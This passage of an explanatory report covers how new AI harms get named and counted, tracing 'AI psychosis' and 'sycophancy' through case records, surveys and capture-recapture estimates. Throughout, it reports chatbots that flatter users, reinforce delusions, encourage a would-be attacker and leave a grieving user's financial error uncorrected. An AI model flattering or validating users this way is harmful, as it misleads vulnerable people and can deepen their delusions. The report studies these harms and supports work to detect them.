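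4. Back-code, which means going through old reports to find cases that staff filed under something else. Searchers have to use ordinary words such as "died", "gentle" and "mistake", since nobody could have used the category's name before it existed.
5. Adopt the category with a date for reviewing it, perhaps six months later. Until then, staff keep counting under the old headings too. At the review they can keep, split, rename or retire the category.

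Names seldom develop in this order. "AI psychosis" was in the headlines well before researchers tested whether two people would apply it alike.

### From a warning to a headline

People use "AI psychosis" for delusions and other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. It is not a formal diagnosis. These are the main dates in its history:

- November 2023: Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in an editorial that chatbots might set off psychosis in people prone to it. According to PsyPost, he thought the danger lay in talking to something that seems alive but is known to be a machine, especially if it confirms far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he invented examples, and he urged clinicians to get to know the technology. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* adds that users, and especially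 their relatives, have been writing to him about such experiences since that year.
- March 2025: The mother from Utah complained to the FTC about her son's breakdown. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency that blamed chatbots for causing or amplifying delusions and paranoia.
- May 2025: *Rolling Stone* described users who believed that ChatGPT had made them prophets. What appears to be the earliest database entry, OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), has the date 20 May.
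- June 2025: The *New York Times* and the news site Futurism published more cases, and Futurism used the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106*, dated 13 June, covers several of these cases.
- August 2025: The Human Line Project was collecting accounts of harm. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and lawsuits about delusions followed.
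- September 2025: O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the term had "emerged recently".
- October 2025: OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.
- Late 2025: Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first clinical case reports.
- 2026: Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and researchers in Denmark and the United States published searches of hospital records.

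Language models write the titles in the OECD's monitor, and the summary of its entry mentions experts who warned of "digital psychosis". A model may therefore have put the word "psychosis" into an official database before psychiatrists had agreed on whether it fitted.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. This figure doesn't measure AI psychosis, because some people are psychotic or manic in any week regardless of chatbot use, and the estimate doesn't separate out those whom ChatGPT made worse. Santa Clara University points out that the same announcement claimed the company had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

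The announcement became a database entry of its own, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which combines mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence.

### Back-coding hospital records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, carried out the back-coding step on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started with 578,058 records, dated from December 2022 to April 2026, of 215,712 people who had received mental health care. They searched the notes for AI-related words and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded chance matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

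| Group | What the notes describe | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 |
| AI-related psychotic content | A delusion about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 |
| Neutral | Ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes | 17 |

Putting people with delusions about AI in a separate group narrows the definition of the harm. A man who believes that an AI is spying on him, but who has never used a chatbot, has not been harmed by one. Without the separate group, the researchers might have counted 56 cases instead of 28.

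The raters agreed on 86.1% of their judgments, and a third person settled the rest. The researchers don't report kappa, but if both raters used the groups in the same proportions as the final results, they would have agreed on about 35% by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.79. That is much higher than the 0.52 for judging delusions in the Human Line Project's accounts, perhaps because clinicians had written the notes.

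A search of patient records can find only what staff wrote down. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". It found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. Østergaard, who led the work, thinks that part of the rise in such notes is due to greater awareness among staff, and that many more cases have gone undetected.

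The Danish rate is 0.07%, about five times Vanderbilt's 0.013%, partly because the Danish team also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It matches OpenAI's estimate only by coincidence, since the Danish rate is a share of patients over nearly three years and OpenAI's is a share of users in a week. For the same reason, Bergson and colleagues have little basis for writing that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's.

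### How long recognition took

The detection lag for AI psychosis depends on what counts as its first trace and as recognition. Back-coding older records gives an earlier first trace than the complaints do. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 entered the notes after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the other four must predate the release.

| Starting point | To the first database entry (May 2025) | To OpenAI's estimate (October 2025) | To the Vanderbilt definition (October 2026) |
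|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's warning, November 2023 | 18 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| Earliest hospital notes, by May 2024 | At least 12 months | At least 17 months | At least 29 months |
| Complaint to the FTC, March 2025 | 2 months | 7 months | 19 months |

The best single figure is probably "at least 17 months". Østergaard's editorial was a prediction, so it can't be the first trace of a harm. The early database entries recorded the events, but not as a new category. For instance, software filed *Incident 1106* under "Overreliance and unsafe use". In its estimate, OpenAI at least treated psychosis and mania as something to count, although a stricter reader could require a tested definition, which would make the figure 29 months.

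A company that measured from the first formal complaint would report a lag of seven months and appear much quicker. Back-coding can only move the first trace earlier, so an organisation that searches its old records thoroughly will report a longer lag than one that doesn't. Comparisons between organisations therefore need to account for how far back each one looked.

### Is "AI psychosis" a good name?

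The argument for the name is mostly practical, because relatives can search for it, find other families and tell a doctor what they suspect. A Danish case shows how publicity can also help. In spring 2025 a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness was admitted to hospital, convinced that he could help Europe resist American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He mentioned that some of his ideas had come from ChatGPT, but the staff didn't pursue it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he got in touch. His psychiatrist then read the chat log, saw how grandiose his delusions had been and settled on a diagnosis of a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The article led to this diagnosis, but it might have done so even if it had used a different name for the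 problem.

Psychiatrists object to both halves of the term "AI psychosis". James MacCabe of King's College London, whom O'Toole quotes from *Wired*, calls "psychosis" a misnomer. He sees no evidence that chatbots affect hallucinations or other features of psychosis besides delusions, and prefers "AI delusional disorder". But the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* classes delusional disorder as a psychotic disorder, so "psychosis" is imprecise rather than wrong. The Vanderbilt records also give little support to MacCabe's alternative. None of the 28 patients had a main diagnosis of delusional disorder, while seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. However, people who have only delusions may never reach a hospital.

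John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after the news stories and didn't get one. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, which drowns out anyone whose psychosis a chatbot really did cause. He and two colleagues propose recording the chatbot's role instead:

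- A catalyst triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms that already exist.
- A co-author helps to develop a harmful story over time and encourages risky acts.
- An object is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

Bergson and colleagues applied these roles to their 28 patients and found 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts, no co-authors and one case that fitted none of the roles. The raters agreed 83.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.68, estimated as before. Finding only three catalysts supports Torous's view that such cases are rare. The absence of co-authors is less informative, because a doctor's notes would seldom show how a story had developed over thousands of messages. Torous's example of a co-author case is the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill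 the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him. If that case counts as a first trace, the detection lag is almost four years.

Clinics' low case numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that this harm is rare. Torous notes that people don't come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness, but the Danish patient told staff about ChatGPT and they still missed its importance. The numbers will not mean much until clinics ask every patient about chatbots, as Bergson and colleagues recommend.

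Another objection is that the condition isn't new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that people with psychosis have always worked the latest technology into their delusions. It concedes that chatbots differ from books and films in one important way, because they converse. Torous similarly points out that a doctor can convincingly tell a patient that the TV is not talking to them.

The name "AI psychosis" also leaves out some of the people harmed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as less obvious harms, along with "spiritual awakening" experiences that can be profoundly destabilising without being recognised as mental illness. Someone who lost a job and a marriage during such an awakening might read about AI psychosis and conclude that it didn't apply to them.

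Some researchers have chosen more cautious wording. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, write of "AI-associated delusions", which doesn't commit them to a cause. Shah and Morrin (2026) separate the drugs' role from the chatbot's in their title, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A label for records should be equally cautious. "Delusions or mania during heavy chatbot use" describes what staff can observe, and a separate field can hold the chatbot's suspected role. "AI psychosis" should stay in the index because people will search for it.

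### The trouble with "sycophancy"

People can use the same word for a harm and mean different things by it. Many users called ChatGPT's flattery "glazing", while researchers and companies settled on "sycophancy". In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that "sycophancy" was used for behaviours ranging from agreeing with a false claim to holding back criticism. They sorted these behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly (explicit) or through tone, framing and omission (implicit). The table gives the number of papers on each kind, and some papers cover several.

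| | Factual claims | Opinions and values | Traits, such as intelligence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it was. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, although the average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.96.

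The two figures are consistent. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a large enough group produces a stable average even when its members differ widely. When r is 0.184, the average of two experts' ratings has a reliability of only 0.31, and reaching 0.80 takes 18 experts. An incident database can't have 18 people read every report. Staff with a written definition might be more reliable than the experts, who rated brief descriptions using their own understanding of the word.

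The experts' disagreement matters in Idris's case. His chatbot did not mention the double-counted pension, which a rater could classify as failing to correct a factual error, a form of implicit sycophancy towards his position. The rater could equally decide that the chatbot was sparing his feelings, which is implicit sycophancy towards him as a person. The experts rated implicit behaviours 1.20 on average when they concerned a user's position, but only 0.14, close to neutral, when they concerned the person. Two raters could therefore reach different conclusions from the same report, depending on which description came to mind first.

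Tests of models have the same problem. Ye and colleagues note that one benchmark, SycEval, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while another, ELEPHANT, ranks Gemini as the least. SycEval tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and ELEPHANT tests how a model gives personal advice. A company could train its model to resist factual challenges and announce that sycophancy had fallen, even though the model still flattered users when giving personal advice.

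*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as requiring a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", meaning independent judgment or appropriate correction. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement don't count by themselves. The definition would probably include Idris's case, if a mention of grief counts as a cue, and would exclude a kind reply that also pointed out the error. But raters still have to decide when a correction was "appropriate", so the definition needs testing.

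A California bill, SB 1119, instead defines behaviour as "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This avoids an argument about which behaviours qualify, but a regulator would have to show which ones impair autonomy. Ye and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't address that.

Researchers don't often ask users how they perceive a model's behaviour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the sycophancy measures it reviewed recorded people's perceptions. It recommends a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't measure perception.

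### What can go wrong with a name

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" to describe how concepts of harm tend to expand to cover new kinds of experience and milder cases. For example, the Vanderbilt researchers' count would double from 28 to 56 if they dropped the requirement that a patient had used a chatbot, and would reach 73 if they included every psychotic patient whose notes mentioned AI. A newspaper could report either increase as a surge in cases even though no more people had become ill.

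A concept can also grow because people have learned something. Telling Replika's users that "sexual harassment" couldn't apply to a chatbot would probably have helped no one. So the sensible precaution is to date each version of a definition and, when the definition widens, to publish the count under both the old and new versions, as the EEOC's two totals for 2010 suggested. Recording severity separately would also show whether the new cases are mostly mild.

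When people learn how others have classified them, they can change their behaviour or reinterpret their memories, which then changes what the classification has to cover. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. A user who reads about AI psychosis may reinterpret an intense but harmless month as an illness, while another may hide real symptoms to avoid the label. Either reaction would change later reports, and investigators might mistake that change for a discovery about chatbots.

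But learning a name can also correct a mistaken view of one's own experience, as "postpartum depression" might have done for Wendy Sanford. A form can limit looping by saving the account before showing any labels, and investigators can also note whether an account predates the publicity. The Danish patient made the connection after reading an article, but his story is convincing partly because his chat log was months older.

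A medical term may draw attention to the patient's brain and away from the product. Østergaard and a colleague had made a related complaint about calling AI errors "hallucinations", a term they considered imprecise and potentially stigmatising. They suggested specific labels such as "hasty generalization" instead (Center for Humanities Computing, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*). "AI psychosis" has the opposite fault, because it applies a diagnosis to a problem that a design decision may partly explain.

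Some evidence suggests that chatbot design matters. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) summarises tests of five chatbots on simulated users with psychosis. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer answers. When products respond differently to the same symptoms, the illness can't explain the difference. The timing of the Vanderbilt cases is weaker evidence. About 86% of them came after GPT-4o's release, but that time made up 57% of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish causation.

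The argument for a medical term is that it brings in doctors, who can treat people. It doesn't have to exclude other causes either. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for a mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false output. The danger of excluding other causes is greatest in a record with room for only one. The heading for *Incident 1106*, "Overreliance and unsafe use", describes something the user did, although the same entry lists the AI as the main cause.

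Powerful institutions can also take over a term at the expense of the people who coined it, which the philosopher Emmalon Davis calls epistemic appropriation. "Woke" began among Black Americans as a word for awareness of injustice, but many others now use it as an insult, so its first users can no longer rely on it to make themselves understood. An AI company could do something similar with less hostility. Users who complain about glazing may mean that a chatbot talked them into a bad decision. If the company relabels this "sycophancy" and measures it by how well the chatbot resists factual challenges, it can report progress on a problem its users never raised. Ye and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules clearly address implicit forms of sycophancy.

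A complaint needs a term that the company understands, so refusing to share a word wouldn't help. Instead, the people who first described the harm could have a formal role in each review, with their original accounts attached to the definition. This would let them object if the official version no longer covered what had happened to them.

### When a provisional label is better than none

Staff have to weigh the risks of naming a harm against those of waiting. Without a label, they scatter similar reports across headings such as billing, misinformation and mental health, and nobody counts them together. A provisional label is worth having when people may be getting hurt now, reports would otherwise be scattered, and staff can easily withdraw it. It is a bad idea when a court, an insurer or a doctor is likely to treat it as a finding. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions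 or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) takes the right approach, using "AI psychosis" as a description without proposing a new diagnosis.

By this standard, a label for chatbot delusions was justified by spring 2025, when relatives were complaining to a regulator and users were writing to OpenAI's executives. Waiting for strong clinical evidence would have taken much longer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

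The AI Incident Database normally requires a published source, but it waives this requirement for a "variant", a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Even an imperfect entry can therefore allow the database to accept accounts from people whom no journalist has interviewed. But an entry that is too narrow will exclude some of them. An earlier title of *Incident 1106*, preserved in the database's *Report 5337*, named only ChatGPT. The current title refers to "Chatbots", and the entry now includes users of Microsoft's Copilot.

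Idris's team can use a provisional label, because correcting a wrong one would take little more than a few hours of relabelling. Suppose four more bereaved users report missed errors over the summer. The team files all five reports under "fewer corrections after a bereavement", cross-references them to sycophancy and sets a review for January. By then it has searched two years of old support tickets and found three similar cases. One is from a woman whose husband had left her, which falls outside the definition because nobody had died. The reviewers widen the label to "fewer corrections after a personal loss", record the count as seven under the old wording and eight under the new, and ask Idris whether the new label still describes what happened to him.

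## Measuring what the channels still miss

Idris's team found eight reports of a chatbot that corrects people less after a loss, but can't tell from them whether the other users were fine or just never wrote in. Everyone who runs a detection system has this problem, because missed harms leave no record to count, so the true total is unknown.

Automatic monitoring doesn't solve this problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. People's reports about generative AI were false alarms 6.6% of the time, compared with 11.0% for monitors.

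One monitor in the study sends an alert when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. It would detect a broken server but not a bad answer, and Chen and colleagues note that users often report bad answers. Monitoring was also immature because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The share may therefore have changed.

The finding is a good reason to keep a channel open to people, but it is poor evidence about harm to users. Of the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance, such as slow service, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output. The chatbot that encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions for three weeks was working well by these standards. Many of the people who raised incidents were engineers whose job was to notice faults. The 38.3% is also a share of detected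 incidents, so it excludes those that both people and monitors missed.

### Four measures of a detection system

An operator can still measure how its own system behaves. These measures are all useful, but a poor system can score well on any of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Time from a harm's first traces to its recognition as a category | Harms that nobody has recognised don't count |
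| Share under "other" | Reports filed under "other", divided by all reports | Staff may force odd reports into familiar categories |
| Back-coding yield | Old cases found per 1,000 old reports searched | A low yield may mean a rare harm or a bad search |
| Share of unfounded categories | New categories withdrawn for lack of evidence, divided by all those reviewed | Staff may name only harms that are already obvious |

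A regulator that misses most new harms can have a shorter average lag in recognising them than one that catches them all. If ten harms appear in the same month, a regulator that recognises two after three months and never notices the rest has an average lag of three months, while one that recognises all ten after nine months has an average lag of nine. An operator should therefore publish the number of harms behind the average. It should also publish the dates it used, since the lag for "AI psychosis" ranged from two to 35 months depending on the dates chosen. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for incident reports has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but doesn't formally define them.

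A rising share of reports under "other" may mean that a new harm has appeared, or only that the list of categories is out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A low share can be worse, because new harms may be filed under existing categories. The British medicines regulator filed electric shocks under "paraesthesia", so none of those reports went into "other" and this measure would have missed them. One check is to have a second reader classify a random sample of filed reports without seeing their original categories, and count how many that reader puts under "other".

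The Vanderbilt search for AI psychosis found about 0.13 cases per 1,000 patients. The harm may be rare, staff may not have recorded it, or the search may have missed it. A method from research on road accidents could help test the search. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) took confirmed collisions with animals, relabelled a quarter, a half or three-quarters of them as ordinary crashes, and measured how many of those its model could recover.

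A complaints team could estimate how many cases its searches miss by removing the label from 40 known cases and mixing them into the old files. If the searchers find 30 of the 40, they are finding about three-quarters of the cases. If they also find 90 other cases, that would suggest a total of about 120, not counting the test cases. This estimate is probably too low, because somebody had already recognised the 40 test cases, and the rest may be harder to spot.

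A company that never withdraws a category as unfounded probably waits too long to name new ones. Provisional labels are easy to drop, so two unfounded categories out of ten may be acceptable if the company finds the other eight sooner. The count of unfounded categories should exclude those retired because the company fixed the fault and those not yet reviewed. A company also has a motive to call complaints about its own product unfounded, so outsiders should help decide.

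### Estimating a total from two lists

None of these measures gives the number of people harmed. Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. Biologists first used it to count fish in closed reservoirs. They caught some fish, marked them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch carried a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Lists of complaints can take the place of the catches. Say that 120 people have complained to a company about a harm and 80 have complained to a regulator, with 16 people on both lists. The company's list contains 16 of the regulator's 80 complainants, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of everyone harmed, the total is 120 / 0.2 = 600. In general:

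estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

The estimate here is 120 × 80 / 16 = 600. The lists contain 184 different people (120 + 80 − 16), so the estimate implies that another 416 complained to neither body.

The formula depends on four assumptions, which Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) set out in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*:

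- The population is closed, so nobody joins or leaves it between the two lists.
- Everyone has the same chance of getting onto a given list, and that chance is above zero.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't affect the chance of being on the other.
- Staff match people across the lists without mistakes.

Complaints about AI fit none of the four assumptions well. New users suffer the harm every week, so the total keeps changing. A support group may help its members write to both the company and the regulator, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the company satisfies people so quickly that they never contact the regulator, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* advises using at least three lists, because researchers need an extra one to check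 whether the others are independent. Many complaints are also anonymous, which makes matching difficult. If staff recognise only eight of the 16 people who complained to both, the estimate doubles to 1,200.

### The people who can't get onto a list

Suppose another 600 people suffered the same harm but can't describe it well enough to report it to either body. The true total is now 1,200, but the estimate stays at 600 because the company's 120, the regulator's 80 and the 16 on both lists don't change. The estimate would be the same however many such people there were.

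Capture–recapture estimates how many people could have reported a harm but happened not to. It cannot count people who lack the concepts to describe the harm, because they have no chance of appearing on the lists it compares. When a harm is unnamed, those are the people an investigator most needs to find.

Adding more lists doesn't remove the need for assumptions about the people who appear on none of them. For 2013, the Home Office estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery, based on records from the police, charities and other bodies. The records named 2,744 people, but 2,523 of them appeared on only one list, so the estimate relied heavily on how the lists overlapped for the other 221. Binette and Steorts (2021) explain in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that researchers always have to assume some relationship between the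 people on the lists and those on none, which the lists can't reveal or be used to test.

The method is more reliable when the event is unmistakable. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate that the conflict in Gaza killed 59,441 people between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, about 26% more than the official count. Someone who reports a death can say what happened, although a family that dies together may leave nobody to report it. Even for deaths, the 95% interval ran from 50,708 to 68,173, and the estimate was about 10% below earlier ones.

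Investigators also have to decide what to count. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) treats the number of unreported incidents and the number of deaths in them as separate unknowns. The same distinction matters for entries in AI incident databases.

### What surveys ask

A survey can reach people who never complained, and they can far outnumber those who did. Arturo Bejar, who once led Facebook's work on user safety, gave figures for Instagram to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). In surveys, 51% of users said they had a negative experience each week. Of those, 1% reported the content, and 2% of the people who reported it got it taken down. Out of a million users, that makes 510,000 with bad experiences, 5,100 who reported the content and about 100 who got it removed. These figures are a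 real example of the losses illustrated by the invented chain of proportions.

Surveys can be wrong as well. The first results suggested that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, but Instagram's researchers later revised this to 13%.

The wording of a survey about AI largely determines which harms it can find. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, and 67% said they had experienced some form of harm a few times. But the question offered only four online harms that "may have been AI-generated": false information (61%), financial fraud (58%), deepfakes (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). For each, at least 20% of people weren't sure whether AI was involved. Someone who had once seen a fake video of a politician could count as harmed, but a user grieving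 for an AI companion that had been withdrawn had no option to select. The sample is a strength, because the researchers included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, who may be less likely to use a complaints channel.

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, came closer to unnamed harms by asking about feelings and habits. In May 2026 they surveyed 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 users of large language models. Of the users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Yet when asked how AI had affected their abilities, 42% said it had improved their critical thinking and only 8% said it had made it worse. These results could both be true, since the people who gain may not be the ones who become dependent, but reporting either alone could give a very different impression. The word "manipulated"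 also gives respondents a concept, as it did in the survey on dark patterns.

The effect of the format is clearest when the same people answer two versions of a question. For *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, researchers asked American chatbot users in October 2023 how harmful they found the tools, and 51% chose "somewhat" or worse. When the users then explained in a sentence or two why their experience could or could not be harmful, most wrote that the tools were not harmful. Those who mentioned harms mostly wrote about lost jobs, cheating students and inaccurate information. The words "could or could not" invite speculation, so the answers are weak evidence of what users had experienced.

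A better survey for unnamed harms would ask about people's lives before mentioning AI. It could ask whether they have slept less than usual this month, stopped seeing someone they used to see, or made a decision they now find hard to explain. Questions about AI use would come afterwards, so that researchers could compare heavy users with similar people who use it little. Differences between the groups could show researchers which problems to investigate, but they wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because lonely people may both sleep badly and talk to chatbots more.

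Researchers can also measure how naming a harm changes what people report by asking a random half of respondents whether an AI has manipulated them and the other half whether one has urged them to stay. If 5% say yes to the first question and 15% to the second, many people have probably been urged to stay without calling it manipulation, though some of them may have found the urging harmless.

Bejar describes an earlier Facebook tool that worked similarly. It asked teenagers what was happening, what they felt and how strongly, in language the company had tested with them. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82% as the tool developed, although it also came to cover more kinds of problem. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to the staff, so reviewers who saw only the content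 would have dismissed those cases.

Surveys work badly for rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a sample of 1,163 users will contain about one case. If 1% of the unaffected users say yes by mistake, the survey will also record about 12 false reports.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents mixes together how readily people report, how much they use AI and how often that use harms them. A yearly survey can include separate questions about all three.

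### Planted test reports

The operator can write test reports, send them through the ordinary channel and track where they go. This shows what happens to a report after someone sends it, which a survey doesn't.

The most informative version uses 20 pairs of reports. One report in each pair describes an event with an established term such as "sycophancy", and the other describes the same event in plain words. If 18 of the reports with established terms reach an investigator but only six of the plain ones do, the channel depends heavily on vocabulary. Maya's account of her father's emails would make a good plain report because it contains no technical term.

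Staff should know that some reports are tests, but not which ones. Someone outside the team keeps the list of tests and removes them from the statistics afterwards. The operator shouldn't plant fake emergencies, because a trained person might spend hours on one while a real emergency waits. An outsider testing a regulator should send a true account instead of an invented one.

A major limitation of planted reports is that their writers must be able to describe the harm, so the tests miss the earlier stage at which people with unnamed harms drop out. Genuine accounts written before a harm had a name, used with the writers' permission, would be more realistic than anything staff could make up.

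### Interviews with people who reported nothing

To learn about the 600 people who can't report, somebody has to find them. A company could choose users at random, including some who have closed their accounts, and ask them to talk through a few recent days. The interviewer would not mention AI until the person did, and might ask permission to speak to a relative.

Suppose the product in the earlier example has 60,000 users and has harmed 1,200 of them, or 2%. Interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen users should find about 20 who were harmed. Applying that 2% rate to all 60,000 users gives the correct total of 1,200, whereas the overlap between the complaint lists gave 600. The margin of error is wide, since finding 20 cases is compatible with a total from about 750 to 1,850, but even the low end of that range is above the earlier estimate.

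The interviews can also correct the capture–recapture estimate. About three of the 20 would be among the 184 people who had complained, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 184 / 3, or roughly 1,230. Only one of the two lists has to give everyone an equal chance of being included, and random selection does that even for people who could never have filed a complaint. But with an overlap of three, one match more or less would change the estimate by hundreds.

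This assumes that people agree to talk and that the interviewer recognises the harm. The people worst affected may refuse. An interviewer who expects to find dependence may read it into any mention of a chatbot, so a second person should read the transcripts without knowing who uses the product heavily.

A thousand interviews are expensive, so many operators will ask experts for a plausible range instead. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. If the experts thought the harm had affected between 200 and 50,000 people, the company should report the 184 known complainants as a minimum and leave the total blank.
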